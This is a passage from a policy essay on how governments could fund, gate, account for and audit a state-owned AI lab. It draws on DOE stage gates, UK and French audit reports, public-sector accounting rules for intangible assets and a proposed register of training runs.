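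British research laboratories show why a government might want to do this. The National Audit Office reports that the Science and Technology Facilities Council, which runs some of the country's largest research facilities, spends about £6 million a year on maintaining its estate but has a repair backlog of around £360 million. The problem is worse at English universities, which would need about £5.6 billion to restore their research infrastructure to full working order. Managers can postpone a repair more easily than they can turn down a new instrument. Safety testing has a similar disadvantage because it rarely makes a model more capable, and its benefits are hard to see when nothing goes wrong.

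Ring-fencing guarantees a sum for a particular purpose, but the sum may be too small. In 2025–26 UKRI gave universities £233 million for research infrastructure. Of that, £59 million was reserved for maintenance, about one percent of the estimated backlog. UKRI plans to reserve separate funding for existing facilities from 2027–28 but has not decided how much.

A laboratory could also weaken a ring-fence by charging ordinary product work to the safety budget, such as the salaries of staff who make a chatbot more polite, or by using the new money to replace what it already spent on testing. A better ring-fence would name the work it covers, such as outside tests, protecting the model's parameters from theft and investigating incidents, and would require the laboratory to maintain its previous safety spending. It should also cover compute, because a safety team with money but no time on the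 supercomputer cannot test a large model. If the Apertus team had reserved 5 percent of its 10 million GPU hours for safety testing, its testers would have had 500,000 hours that nobody could reassign to training.

### The Department of Energy's five decisions

The US Department of Energy has one of the most detailed systems of stage gates in government, which it uses for particle accelerators, nuclear plants and other large capital projects. In August 2026 the department replaced its long-standing rules, Order 413.3B, with Order 413.3C, *Program and Project Management for the Acquisition of Capital Assets* (2026). The full requirements apply to projects above $50 million, or above the statutory threshold for minor construction if that is higher. The minor construction threshold was $30 million in 2023.

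A laboratory contractor must follow the version of the order in its contract, so the new version does not bind every laboratory at once. The operating contract of Fermilab, the particle physics laboratory near Chicago, lists the new version with the date 18 August 2026.

Each project passes through five "critical decisions", numbered from zero:

- **CD-0, mission need.** Officials identify something the department needs to do but cannot do with what it has. They must describe the need without choosing a particular machine or building, and give a rough range for the cost.
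- **CD-1, choice of alternative.** They compare ways of meeting the need and choose one. The comparison must be independent of the contractor that would manage construction. If the top of the cost range later grows by more than half before the next decision, they must reconsider the choice.
- **CD-2, performance baseline.** The department fixes the scope, total cost, completion date and minimum performance. Its project management office prepares a separate cost estimate for projects of $100 million or more.
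- **CD-3, start of construction.** Once reviewers are satisfied that the project is ready, the department can commit the bulk of the money. It can approve some early purchases, such as parts with long delivery times, before this point.
- **CD-4, start of operations.** The department checks that the finished project meets the minimum performance it promised and is ready to use.

The Deputy Secretary decides on projects of $1 billion or more, and under secretaries decide on those from $300 million up to $1 billion. Lower officials can decide on smaller projects, and the order also lets the department delegate authority over these to the contractor that runs the laboratory. This saves time but gives the contractor more control over projects it has an interest in approving. The order partly addresses this conflict of interest with a rule that a project's owner should never be the only person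 estimating its cost.

For the more hazardous nuclear facilities, the gates include safety reviews. The team must complete at least 90 percent of the design before CD-2, and must prepare a full safety analysis and undergo a readiness review before CD-4. A designated safety official, separate from the project's director, approves the analysis. A programme with a good record can be exempted from other parts of the order, but not from its nuclear safety requirements.

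If a project can no longer meet its baseline, the responsible official must decide whether to end the project or set a new baseline. An investigation into what went wrong must come first. Without this rule, a project can exceed its budget even though no one has decided that it should continue.

### What the gates could ask of a training run

A training run on a machine the laboratory already owns would normally be an operating cost, so it would pass through none of these gates. The order also excludes grants. The table therefore illustrates what a sponsoring ministry could ask if it adapted the five decisions to a large training run.

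| Gate | Question for a capital project | Possible questions for a training run |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CD-0 | Why does the department need something new? | Which public task needs another model, and why is an existing one inadequate? |
| CD-1 | Which option is best? | Would fine-tuning or buying access be cheaper than training from scratch? Which dangerous abilities might each option produce? |
| CD-2 | Are the scope, cost and date realistic? | What did small trial models show? What is the limit on GPU hours, including failed runs? Which test results would stop the project? |
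| CD-3 | Is the team ready to build? | Have outside testers signed contracts and reserved compute? Can the team protect the parameters from theft? |
| CD-4 | Does the asset work, and is it ready for use? | What did the outside testers find? Who decided to release, restrict or withhold the model, and who will pay to monitor it? |

CD-3 would be the most powerful gate because the ministry would still control the compute. The ministry could release GPU hours in portions and require tests of the partly trained model before releasing the next portion. CD-4 would come at a more important moment for safety, but the ministry would have less financial leverage because the developer would already have the model. To compensate, the ministry could ban spending public funds on an unapproved release or withhold money for the next run.

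The nuclear comparison is weaker for predicting results. Engineers can complete most of a plant's design before they build it, and use established methods to analyse how it might fail. AI developers can learn a lot from small trial models but may discover new abilities only when they test the large one. The answers at CD-2 would therefore be provisional, and a ministry would learn more by continuing to test during the run than by treating them as final.

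Pausing for those tests can be expensive. At the illustrative price of two francs per GPU hour, the 4,096 processors in the Apertus developers' 90-day estimate would cost about 197,000 francs a day. If they sat idle for six weeks while officials considered the results, the delay would cost more than 8 million francs. The loss would be much smaller on a shared supercomputer, where other researchers could use the processors during the pause. A ministry could also agree on the tests and the passing results in advance, so officials would need to meet only if something unexpected happened.

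A cost threshold could also miss important projects. At that price, the Swiss programme's entire supply of GPU hours would cost far less than the Energy Department's $50 million threshold, and a fine-tuning run that removed a model's safeguards might cost a tiny fraction of that. The Energy Department allows its under secretaries to lower the threshold during development for nuclear projects and complex, first-of-a-kind projects. An AI ministry would need a similar exception based on what a model might be able to do.

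### The price of waiting

Britain's effort to replace its national supercomputer shows how much harm indecision can do. The current machine, ARCHER2, opened in November 2021, 18 months late because its new hardware and software needed extra testing. According to the National Audit Office, it was then the 22nd fastest supercomputer in the world, but would have been 13th if it had opened on time. By early 2026 it had fallen to 88th. Unlike a delay to a bridge, which mostly postpones its benefits, a delay to a supercomputer also uses up some of the short period when the machine is competitive.

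By the time ARCHER2 opened, UKRI had concluded that some scientific questions needed a machine about 50 times as powerful. Officials commissioned a business case for one but did not approve it. Reviews in 2021 and 2023 also found that such a machine was needed, and the second recommended starting immediately so that it would be ready by 2026. DSIT and UKRI drew up another proposal, which the government cancelled in 2024 because of short-term affordability problems.

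The government now plans to spend up to £750 million to build a new machine and run it for five years. At best, it will match the computing power that UKRI originally wanted. In March 2026 the National Audit Office expected ARCHER2 to close that November and its replacement to start in December 2027, 13 months later. UKRI hoped to reduce the disruption by using several smaller systems and giving priority to researchers who would otherwise have used ARCHER2. Even the 2027 date was possible only because the University of Edinburgh happened to have already paid for a large enough electricity connection at the site.

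The business-case process alone does not explain this gap. The National Audit Office criticised DSIT and UKRI for acting too slowly and for lacking an overall computing strategy until recently, and a government can cancel a project for lack of money under any approval system. But the case shows that refusing or postponing approval has harmful consequences, which rarely appear in the budget of the official responsible.

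There is better evidence that the approval process can slow projects. The Office for Value for Money found that a group of eight digital programmes at the UK tax authority had up to 40 approval and assurance points with central government. One programme waited at least two months to award a contract after finishing negotiations with the supplier. At the housing ministry, a low spending limit in 2023–24 put 94 percent of activity under Treasury approval, which often added six weeks or more. That is a long delay for an AI team with processors waiting. However, the office was arguing for its own reforms, and it measured the delays more carefully than any bad spending the checks might have prevented.

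Approving a project too early can be just as harmful. The National Audit Office found that UKRI had fixed some budgets before anyone could understand the costs well, although this criticism was not about the supercomputer. In 2020, UKRI set a maximum budget for upgrading a research aircraft. A year later it approved a business case that called the project "very low risk", even though nobody had carried out detailed feasibility studies. By December 2025 the team had spent £46 million of its £49 million, and two months later UKRI decided to retire the aircraft. UKRI thinks about 81 percent of the new instruments could still be useful on land or at sea.

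Research councils' proposals were optimistic because the councils wrote them to win funding for their own projects and had little reason to dwell on the risks. They also had reason not to ask for money in stages, since a later stage might never receive approval. An AI laboratory would face the same temptation to request the full cost of a large model before its small trials had shown whether the plan would work.

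The National Quantum Computing Centre avoided much of this trouble. UKRI and the ministry then responsible for science adapted their usual procedures so some work could start early. The centre's business case set firm plans for its first five years but gave only indicative goals and costs for the next phase, because nobody knew which kind of quantum computer would work best. The centre paid for seven prototypes based on five technologies. When construction ran late, it rented laboratory space nearby, and it changed the design of one laboratory after an unexpected advance in the field.

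In July 2025 the Treasury approved a budget of at least £287 million over ten years for the next phase. Only one other DSIT programme had a budget extending beyond the current spending period. The National Audit Office praised this approach. It is a good model for a state AI laboratory, although one centre's success does not prove that it would work everywhere. A ministry could guarantee funding for salaries and testing equipment for ten years, but require the laboratory to seek separate approval for each large training run. Safety researchers would then keep their jobs even if a run was refused approval, and the laboratory would have less reason to hide bad results.

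The quantum centre still struggled to hire and keep staff, partly because of competition from industry and partly because the Science and Technology Facilities Council imposed a hiring freeze from September 2024 to September 2025.

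## What should a state AI lab have to report?

A government-owned AI developer's sponsoring ministry and the legislature rely mostly on the developer's own reports to learn how it used its funding. The reports that public bodies ordinarily produce would show fairly well what the developer bought, but little about the models it trained. A register listing each training run's cost, approver, tests and outcome could supply much of the missing information.

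### The ordinary reports

Suppose an invented British state lab spends £2,000 million a year, and its managers keep this ledger:

| Item | £ million | Share of spending |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Compute: largest training run | 300 | 15% |
| Compute: other training and experiments | 500 | 25% |
| Compute: serving users | 400 | 20% |
| Staff | 400 | 20% |
| Buildings and power | 200 | 10% |
| Data | 100 | 5% |
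| Safety and security | 100 | 5% |
| **Total** | **2,000** | **100%** |

Few people outside the lab would see this much detail. Its annual accounts would cover its income, spending, assets and debts, and would usually appear several months after the year ended. Accountants tend to group spending by what an organisation bought, not how it used it. Staff costs would probably have their own line, but rented compute might be grouped with data and security contractors under "purchased services". If the lab owned its processors, their cost would appear as depreciation, which spreads the purchase price over the years of use. The notes to the accounts could reveal more, because public bodies usually have to disclose large contracts they have signed but not yet paid for. A £900 million commitment to rent processors over the next three years, for example, would be a good clue to the lab's plans.

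Budget execution reports are more timely. Every month or quarter, they compare the lab's spending and commitments with its appropriation. If the lab rented processors for its largest run and paid for them over three months, its monthly spending would rise from about £142 million to £242 million, and a finance official would almost certainly notice. But if it had bought the processors two years earlier, its spending would barely change during the run, so the official could not detect the run from the report.

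Performance indicators are figures that should show whether a body is meeting its objectives. For an AI lab, they might include the number of people using its models, the cost of each answer and the share of the time the service works. To learn much about safety, the ministry would have to ask for a safety indicator as well.

The lab would also have to report contingent liabilities, which are debts it may owe depending on an uncertain event. Authors might be suing it for training a model on their books, or it might have promised to cover a hospital's losses if a model gave bad medical advice. Under the usual rules, a body records a liability if it will probably have to pay and can estimate the amount, describes it in the notes if payment is only possible, and can leave it out if the chance is remote. British public bodies must also disclose remote liabilities from promises such as guarantees.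 A British lab would therefore have to disclose its promise to the hospital, but might not have to disclose the risk of a serious accident that its managers thought very unlikely.

Finally, the lab would report its dealings with related parties, meaning its senior managers, their close relatives, and organisations that control the lab or that it controls. These reports could show, for example, that the lab bought data from a company owned by its director's husband, or that another state body gave it free computing time. The International Public Sector Accounting Standards Board (IPSASB), whose rules many governments use, generally exempts routine dealings on normal terms from disclosure. IPSASB (2025) has chosen its related-party standard for a pilot review.

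### Costs that move or disappear

Even the managers' ledger is less precise than it looks. The lab may use the same processors to answer users during the day and run experiments at night, and it will keep some idle in case demand jumps. Suppose the idle time costs £60 million a year. If managers count it as part of serving users, the reported cost of serving users is £400 million, as in the table. If they count it as spare capacity for experiments, that cost falls by 15 percent to £340 million, although the processors have done the same work.

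Compute that another public body supplies for free is even easier to miss. If a national supercomputing centre provided the lab's largest run without charge, the lab's spending would fall to £1,700 million and its most important project would be missing from its accounts. Free time on a shared machine, like the Apertus team's, resembles what accountants call a service in kind. Public-sector standards allow a body to record such services but don't require it to. To compare labs, a ministry would have to make them all report the hours they used and value those hours at a common rate.

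Electricity causes a similar problem. The price of rented compute normally includes power, while a lab with its own machines pays for power separately, so two labs could do the same training and report quite different compute costs.

Research spending is also hard to separate from the cost of running a service. The International Accounting Standards Board (IASB), which writes the accounting rules that listed companies in most countries follow, has encountered this problem in its review of intangible assets. IASB staff consulted companies, accountancy firms and investors for *Other potential test cases, including data resources and artificial intelligence-related data* (2026). Many said that when developers continually update an AI application, it can be hard to tell which work is research, development, enhancement or maintenance. An engineer at the invented lab might spend the morning fixing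 a chatbot and the afternoon using its conversations to improve the next model, but her whole salary would appear under staff.

Salaries also make the safety line unreliable. If the lab employed 200 safety researchers at £200,000 each, £40 million of its safety spending would appear under staff, and the cost of the processors they used for tests would appear under compute. The £100 million for "safety and security" might mostly pay for guards and protection against hackers. A later section takes up the harder question of whether readers could learn anything about the lab's safety decisions even from a correct figure.

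### Twelve auditors look for the AI budget

Whole governments also struggle to identify their AI spending. Public auditors in twelve countries learned this while preparing *Parallel Audit on AI* (2026), a report from EUROSAI, the association of Europe's public audit institutions. Israel's state auditor coordinated the work, which ran from May 2024 to December 2025. The other participating countries were Albania, Estonia, France, Italy, Latvia, Lithuania, North Macedonia, Poland, Romania, Slovakia and Switzerland.

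The auditors voted to examine nine topics: national strategy, budgets, regulation, infrastructure, information security, data, government projects, skilled staff and language technology. They turned these into more than 92 questions, some yes-or-no, some asking for figures and some open-ended. They sorted the open-ended answers into common categories so that they could be compared. Not every institution could get an answer to every question.

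Of the eleven countries that answered the question about budgets, only five (45 percent) reported a clearly defined budget for AI. The other six had no separate, consolidated AI budget. They often paid for AI through broader programmes for digital services or innovation, and spread the money across several ministries. Some also used European Union funds, so adding up the ministries' own budgets would still not give the national total.

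Five countries explained how they divided their AI spending, but they used different categories. Where they gave figures, computing infrastructure often took the largest share. One country reported spending 49 percent of the money on high-performance computing. Another classed 83 percent as indirect support for AI, linked to high-performance computing, so counting only direct AI projects would have captured 17 percent of the total. Regulation and governance typically received small amounts when countries listed them.

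Outside funding complicated the picture further. About two-thirds of respondents mentioned money from the EU or other international programmes, and 56 percent mentioned partnerships with private firms or other joint funding. (EUROSAI gives the number of responses as ten, but the percentages fit nine.)

The auditors also struggled to compare compute, because few of the eleven countries that answered could state their total capacity in a comparable way. One country reported "thousands of processor cores", which could mean a modest university cluster or a large national machine. All eleven used outside companies for cloud services or computing. The auditors recommended that governments keep a single, current record of the compute they own and rent, and that they separate funding for AI projects from funding for the infrastructure that supports them.

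This audit is only indirect evidence about AI developers. It covered how prepared governments were for AI, including their use of it in public services, and most of its percentages come from about ten answers. A lab has one management and one set of accounts, so it should find its spending more easily than a government with dozens of ministries. But the same confusion could arise if a developer were a consortium with staff at a university, processors at a national centre and grants from three ministries, because no member's accounts would include the full cost of a model.

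The audit also found that the indicators for government AI projects often focused on efficiency more than on service quality, model performance and risk. If a ministry judged its AI lab the same way, the lab could improve its figures by testing less.

### What a trained model is worth in the accounts

A trained model is usually an AI lab's most important product, but it may have no value in the lab's accounts. IPSASB's *International Public Sector Accounting Standard 31, Intangible Assets* (2024) sets the public-sector rule for intangible assets, which are identifiable assets that are neither money nor physical objects, such as patents or software. ETH Zurich, one of the two universities behind Apertus, prepares its accounts under IPSASB's standards. British public bodies and most state-owned companies use versions of IASB's standard for companies, whose tests are nearly the same.

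The rule divides a project into research and development. A body must treat research as an expense, which means the money counts as gone in the year it was spent. Development can create an asset, but only from the day the body can show all of the following:

- it is technically able to finish the asset;
- it intends to finish it and use or sell it;
- it will be able to use or sell it;
- the asset will probably bring in money or be useful;
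- the body has the resources to complete it;
- the body can reliably measure what it is spending on it.

If the body cannot tell where research stops and development starts, it must treat the whole project as research.

The small trial models that the invented lab built before its £300 million run were research. When the main run starts, managers can probably prove that they intend to finish the model and have the money to do so, but a large run can fail, and they may not yet know whether the model will be any good. If they can meet all six conditions only after spending £200 million, when a test shows that the partly trained model already outperforms its predecessor, the last £100 million becomes an asset. The first £200 million remains an expense, and the rule forbids the lab to add it to the asset later, however successful the model is.

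If the lab had bought an identical model from a private company for £300 million, it would normally record the full price. Under the rule, a purchase price counts as evidence that the buyer expects a benefit, so the lab would not have to prove that separately. The model's value in the accounts would therefore be three times as high as if the lab had trained it.

Releasing the model could reduce its book value to zero. A body controls an asset only if it can obtain the benefits and restrict other people's access to them. Once a lab publishes a model's parameters for anyone to download, as the Apertus team did, it can no longer restrict that access. An accountant could reasonably conclude that the model is not the lab's asset, even if millions of people use it.

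In practice, many developers may never record an asset. Some accountancy firms and companies told IASB's staff that businesses typically treat the cost of developing AI applications as an expense, because they can only meet the conditions late in a project. Most of the companies consulted were adapting other firms' models rather than training their own, but a developer training a large new model would have at least as much trouble proving early on that it would work. The company standard also says that spending on "training activities" cannot become an asset, and a few people asked IASB whether this applied to training a model. The public-sector rule contains the same phrase, although its context suggests that the drafters meant staff courses.

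The value of a recorded model then falls on a schedule. If the lab expected its £100 million asset to be useful for four years, it would write off £25 million a year. After four years, the model's recorded value would be zero, but it could still do everything it could when it was new, including anything dangerous. The rule treats most later spending as maintenance, so a cheap fine-tuning run that removed the model's safeguards would probably not change the recorded value.

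The lab could not usually correct this by revaluing the model. The rule permits revaluation only if similar assets trade on an active market, which, according to the rule, is uncommon for intangible assets. This may soon change. In June, IPSASB (2026) decided that public bodies should be able to measure intangible assets held to provide services rather than to make money at "current operational value", which is roughly what the body would pay today for the service the asset can still provide. IPSASB then put a draft of the final rule on its September agenda. The new figure would be more up to date, but it would still be a price. If the cost of compute halved, a model might lose much of its value even though its abilities had not changed.

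The rule for companies is also under review. According to IASB's *Intangible Assets*, 12 of the board's 13 members voted in November 2026 to start examining when a company should record an intangible asset and to improve what it must disclose. The disclosure work may help overseers of AI more. Investors and analysts generally told IASB's staff that they wanted more information about intangible assets rather than more of these assets on balance sheets. They wanted to know how much a company spent on them, where the money came from, and what risks they carried, including how the company governed its AI. A legislature needs much the same information about a state lab.

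### A register of training runs

A register of training runs could provide it. The lab would add an entry before each significant run and complete it afterwards. For the invented lab, one year's register might look like this:

| Run | Compute cost, £ million | Who approved it | Tests | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A: trial models | 60 | Head of research | Internal | Led to a smaller design for run B |
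| B: largest run | 300 (260 approved) | Board | Outside team, halfway through and at the end | Available only to ministries, because it could help with cyberattacks |
| C: fine-tuning of B for a chatbot | 0.4 | Product manager | Outside tests not repeated | Released to the public |
| D: run with new data | 70 | Head of research | None | Abandoned after a hardware fault |
| Small experiments, grouped | 369.6 | Team leaders | Sample checks | None released |
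| **Total** | **800** | | | |

Run C deserves the most attention, but it would be the hardest to find in the accounts. A materiality threshold of one percent of the lab's spending would be £20 million, 50 times the cost of the run. The register, however, shows that the board restricted a model because it could help with cyberattacks, and that a product manager then released a version of it to the public without repeating the outside tests. There may be a good explanation, and an overseer who had read the register would at least know to ask for it, and whom to ask.

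The register would show failed runs. Run D cost £70 million and produced nothing, but in the accounts it would look like any other spending on compute. The register would also show that Run B exceeded its approved cost by £40 million, so the ministry could ask whether anybody had agreed to the increase.

Linking the register to the ledger would make it harder to leave something out. The £800 million total matches the £300 million the lab spent on training plus the £500 million it spent on experiments. Large computing centres use software that logs every job, so an auditor could compare the logs with the register. Suppose the logs showed another £30 million of processor time, less than 4 percent of the total. Repairs or idle machines might account for it, but it could also include a training run big enough to produce a national language model. At an illustrative price of £2 per GPU hour, £30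 million would buy 15 million hours, more than the Swiss programme's 10 million.

This check covers only machines whose logs the auditor can see. If an employee copied the model's parameters and fine-tuned them on rented processors elsewhere, the register would have no record of it, although the rental invoice might appear in the accounts.

### Burden, gaming and security

Researchers could reasonably complain about the paperwork, since a large lab may run thousands of small experiments a year and a separate entry for each would waste a lot of time. The lab could instead group experiments below a set cost, but file a separate entry for any run, however cheap, that produces a model for release or alters a model's safeguards. If that left 200 entries and each took five hours, the work would take 1,000 hours a year, less than one full-time job. Waiting for approvals and outside tests could take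 far longer, but the register need not require either, because "no tests" would be a valid entry. The ministry could decide separately which runs need approval or testing.

Gaming is a more serious problem. In the early 2000s, English ambulance services had to reach 75 percent of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes. Inspectors found evidence that about a third of the services had altered their recorded response times. An AI lab might split one large run into several that were each too small to need a separate entry, or call a product update an experiment. If the ministry rewarded the lab for the percentage of runs it tested, the lab could raise the figure by doing easy tests on harmless models.

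Labs would gain less from splitting up runs if all the runs that contribute to the same model were added together. The ministry could also check a few entries at random against the logs and the testers' own reports. It would probably get more honest entries if it used the register to decide what to investigate rather than as a score. A lab that expects a penalty for every "no tests" entry will be tempted to describe a five-minute check as a test.

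The register could also help a foreign intelligence service learn which model was worth stealing, or a criminal learn which safeguards had failed. The lab could keep detailed results in a separate secure file and put only the tester's name, the date and the conclusion in the register. The ministry and the auditor would see every entry. The public could see a shorter version a few months later, with total costs, the number of runs and the decisions on released models, though some projects would be too secret to include even there.

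The entry for a released model should stay open so the lab can add any serious incident the model later causes. Many governments are poorly prepared to use this information. The World Internet Conference, an international body based in Beijing, assessed 24 countries in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) and found that fewer than 30 percent had relatively stable arrangements for reporting AI incidents and sharing near misses. So a state lab's sponsoring ministry would have to name an official to receive these updates and give that person the authority to demand an explanation.

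## What does a public auditor examine after the money is spent?

Public auditors follow much the same steps in financial, compliance and performance audits, from choosing a subject to checking what happened afterwards, but they examine very different things in each.

The table follows all three at the invented British lab, which spends £2,000 million a year:

| Step | Financial audit | Compliance audit | Performance audit |
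| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Subject | The year's accounts | Whether the £300 million run had the approvals it needed | Whether the lab made good use of its processors |
| Criteria | Accounting rules | The appropriation, the ministry's funding letter, procurement law | A standard the auditor sets in advance, such as how busy the processors should be |
| Evidence | Contracts, invoices, suppliers' confirmations | Committee minutes, signatures, tender papers | Computer logs, interviews, comparisons with other labs |
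| Draft findings | A list of errors | Payments that nobody approved | Processors that sat idle for months |
| Reply | Managers correct the accounts or defend them | Managers find the missing papers or admit there are none | Managers dispute the facts and accept or reject the recommendations |
| Publication | An opinion printed with the accounts | Part of the same opinion, or a separate report | A report to the legislature |
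| Hearing | Rare, unless the opinion is bad | Likely if the sums are large or the breach is embarrassing | Common |
| Follow-up | Next year's audit | Recovery of money, or discipline | A later check on whether the lab acted |

A lab with its own accounts could expect a financial audit every year but might wait a long time for a performance audit. The National Audit Office's *Transparency Report 2025-26* (2026) counts 413 audit certificates against 61 reports on value for money and similar subjects. The Comptroller and Auditor General chooses his own subjects, so a minister cannot stop him from investigating the lab and Parliament cannot order him to. In France the legislature has more say. The Cour des comptes, the public audit institution, wrote *Les agences de programme* (2025), on the bodies that coordinate national research programmes, for the National Assembly's finance committee.

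### When is an error big enough to matter?

A financial auditor starts with the figures most likely to be wrong. At an AI lab these would probably be the computing contracts, the value of any trained models, and the bills that arrive around the end of the year. She would ask the suppliers to confirm how many hours of computing they delivered, compare their answers with the lab's records, and test a sample of smaller payments. If the lab spent £2 billion in a year, and she tested a representative £200 million of spending and found £5 million of errors, she would estimate the error rate at 2.5 percent, or about £50 million for the whole year.

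Whether £50 million is material depends partly on who does the audit. The European Court of Auditors, the EU's external auditor, publishes a threshold of 2 percent for the EU budget. For this lab that would be £40 million, so the estimate would be material. The audit manual that GAO publishes jointly with the US inspectors general generally uses 3 percent of a base such as total spending, which would be £60 million and would leave the estimate below the threshold. Both percentages are conventions. Auditors following the American manual also plan their detailed work around a third of the threshold, here £20 million, because several smaller errors can add up to a material one.

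If the managers correct the accounts, the auditor can give a clean opinion. If they refuse, she gives a qualified opinion, in which she calls the accounts fair except for the problem she describes.

Some errors, such as fraud or a hidden payment to the director's husband, are material by nature, however small. In the UK, a department that exceeds a spending limit set by Parliament can expect a qualified opinion even if the excess is tiny, because it has spent money without Parliament's authority.

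The lab spent £400,000 on fine-tuning a restricted model into a public chatbot, which was far too little to be material by amount. But if the ministry's funding letter had required the board's consent to modify the model, the spending would be unauthorised and the auditor could report the lack of consent, though her report would not address whether the chatbot was dangerous.

Auditors make mistakes too. The National Audit Office reviewed 25 of its own financial audits and found that 17 met its full in-house standards. The outside regulator, which uses narrower tests, passed six of the seven audits it reviewed.

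### Malaysia's missing approvals

Malaysia's Auditor-General recently examined a project at MIMOS Berhad, the country's national applied research company. The government owns MIMOS through the finance minister's holding company, and the science ministry oversees it. MIMOS does some AI research, but the audit concerned MyDigital ID, a system that people use to prove their identity online. The audit is good evidence of how a state auditor treats a technology developer's spending, but not of how one would treat an AI model.

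The home ministry provided an initial RM80 million for the MyDigital ID project. The Auditor-General found that MIMOS had spent RM28.13 million, about 35 percent of that sum, without the required approval, according to Bernama's *RM28.13 mln MyDID project under MIMOS spent without approval* (2026). Nobody had formally presented the spending approvals or the project's progress at the meetings where this should have happened. According to Malaysiakini's *Audit report flags RM28m MyDigital ID spending without approval* (2026), MIMOS spent the money from December 2023 to March 2025, and neither the steering committee nor the technical committee had verified the spending beforehand.

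Biometric Update's *Audit finds spending and governance failures in Malaysia's MyDigital ID* reports that the unapproved spending included RM4.08 million on 11 parts of the project that had no allocation or had exceeded theirs. The auditors also found that RM14.09 million meant for development was spent on resource costs, medical facilities and office equipment, contrary to the rules of the national development plan. The project had acquired security cages and door-access systems without the necessary approval, and nobody had used them.

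The science minister, Chang Lih Kang, accepted that the spending needed the committees' endorsement but denied any leakage of funds. He told parliament that both committees had acknowledged the expenditure in February 2024, a month before the National Security Council took over the project, according to Free Malaysia Today's *No fund leakage in MyDigital ID project, says minister* (2026). His ministry gave a slightly different account, saying that the committees had taken note of MIMOS's plans, rather than its expenditure, that February (MOSTI, 2026).

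Neither version fully answers the auditors. Taking note of a plan is weaker than approving the payments, and a presentation in February 2024 could not have covered what MIMOS actually spent over the following 13 months. The minister's denial also concerns a different question, since spending can be unauthorised even if all the money went to real suppliers for real equipment and none was stolen. The unused doors and cages suggest some waste, but the auditors' figures do not show that the whole RM28.13 million was wasted.

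The auditors could call the payments unapproved only because a letter of 12 December 2023 specified which committee had to endorse the spending. Without such a rule, they could still have called the project badly managed. A ministry that wanted auditors to check an AI lab's safety procedures could likewise put specific requirements in its funding letter. If the letter required a named outside team to test each model before release, the auditor would only need to ask for the team's signed report. A general instruction to develop AI responsibly would leave the auditor little to check.

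The case also shows how money can move out of the body an auditor is examining. In February 2024 MIMOS transferred the RM80 million to a company it had set up for the project a month earlier, according to The Star's *Auditor-General's Report finds weaknesses in MyDigital ID project spending and management* (2026). During the parliamentary debate, the MP Jalaluddin Alias proposed that the auditors examine that company too, Bernama reported. An AI lab that put its computing contracts in a subsidiary would create the same problem, unless the auditor's legal powers clearly extended to the subsidiary.

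### France compares the plan with the spending

The Cour des comptes has audited France's national AI strategy twice. In April 2023 it evaluated the strategy's research and higher-education parts, according to SCAI's *Report of the Cour des Comptes on the national research strategy* (2023). The strategy had an initial €1,527 million in public funding for 2018–2022. The Cour des comptes' *La stratégie nationale pour l'intelligence artificielle* (2025) covered the whole strategy, including a second phase that began in earnest in 2023. Both audits examined a national programme in which more than twenty organisations had a direct role, rather than a single government-owned AI developer.

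The second audit took about nine months. The Cour notified the organisations involved on 21 February 2025, and from March to May its investigators examined about twenty of them and interviewed around fifty people. They sent officials their provisional findings for written comment and held hearings in September. A group of senior auditors settled the draft on 25 September, after one of them had checked its quality as "counter-rapporteur". A committee approved it on 6 October, and the Cour published it in November. French procedure also requires the auditors to send the text to the ministers concerned before publication and to print the ministers' replies with it. This process gives officials a fair chance to correct mistakes and several months' notice of any criticism.

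The most useful part for anyone auditing a lab is a comparison between what the government planned to spend in the first phase and what it committed in the end:

| Purpose | Planned, € million | Committed, € million |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Research | 445 | 588 |
| Defence and security | 410 | 366 |
| Public services and data | 154 | 204 |
| Economy | 390 | 114 |
| Higher education, excluding doctorates | 128 | 0 |
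| **Total** | **1,527** | **1,272** |

The total fell by about a sixth, but the government's priorities changed far more. It committed less than a third of the money planned for the economy and none of the higher-education money. An auditor could make the same comparison at an AI lab and find, for example, that managers had moved half the safety budget into training, but she would still have to ask them why.

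Even these figures are approximate, because the officials in charge had not rigorously tracked what they planned, committed and spent, and had great difficulty reconstructing it for the auditors. The second phase had a simpler budget but started slowly. The state allocated €1.1 billion for 2023–2025, a third less than it had announced, and had used only 35 percent of it by the end of June 2025. A performance auditor should object to the unspent money, even though a financial auditor would not, because the government had said that spreading AI through the economy was urgent.

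The Cour made ten recommendations, none of which concerned the release of a particular model. The most pressing was to create a general secretariat for AI under the prime minister by the end of 2025. Others were to expand computing capacity together with the EU and to keep the government's commitments on trustworthy AI.

### The EU's incomplete list of projects

The European Court of Auditors' special report 08/2024, published on 29 May 2024, also concerned a wider programme. It examined the European Commission's coordination of AI plans and investment, its support for the use of AI, and the research it funded. *European Court of Auditors' Special Report on EU Efforts* (Pingen, 2024) dates the coordination and regulatory work under review to 2018–2023.

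The auditors had some clear numerical targets to judge the spending against. According to the European Court of Auditors (2024), the EU wanted €20 billion of public and private AI investment over 2018–2020 and then €20 billion a year for a decade. The Commission was to contribute €1.5 billion over the first three years and €1 billion a year from 2021 to 2027. Science|Business' *EU missed artificial intelligence targets due to Horizon Europe delay, auditors find* (2024) reports that the EU underspent by €600 million because Horizon Europe, its main research programme, started late in 2021. The Commission also lacked an accurate overview of the AI projects it funded and did not check enough on them after they ended.

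The incomplete list is more worrying than the underspending. A late programme can catch up, but a funder that doesn't know which AI projects it has paid for cannot find out which produced something useful or harmful. The national auditors in the European parallel audit had a similar problem when they looked for their governments' AI budgets.

The official response was polite and rather slow. The Commission published detailed replies alongside the report. Two days later, the secretariat of the Council of the EU, which represents the member states, proposed sending the report to a working party that the auditors would attend (Council of the EU, *European Court of Auditors' special report No 08/2024*, 2024). Later that year the Council welcomed the report and agreed that AI research needed measurable targets and indicators, but added that these should not create extra burdens for the people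 receiving the money or the governments administering it. This caution is reasonable, though it also gives the Commission an excuse to measure less. The auditors normally check what has happened to their recommendations after about three years, which for this report would be 2027.

### What happens if the lab ignores the auditor?

Auditors can rarely force anyone to act. Their findings have effect mainly because somebody else can embarrass, fine or stop paying the people responsible.

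In Britain, the Public Accounts Committee uses National Audit Office reports for most of its inquiries, and it can question a department's top official in public about a failure that the auditors have already documented. The committee cannot dismiss the official or cancel the project, so it relies on embarrassment. Legislators can also use an audit report to attack the policy behind the spending. Assemblée nationale minutes show that when the French finance committee discussed *Les agences de programme*, a speaker used it to argue that universities and national research bodies still followed separate strategies. Antoine Valentin, a French deputy, cited the November AI audit in a written question to the minister, *Stratégie nationale pour l'intelligence artificielle*.

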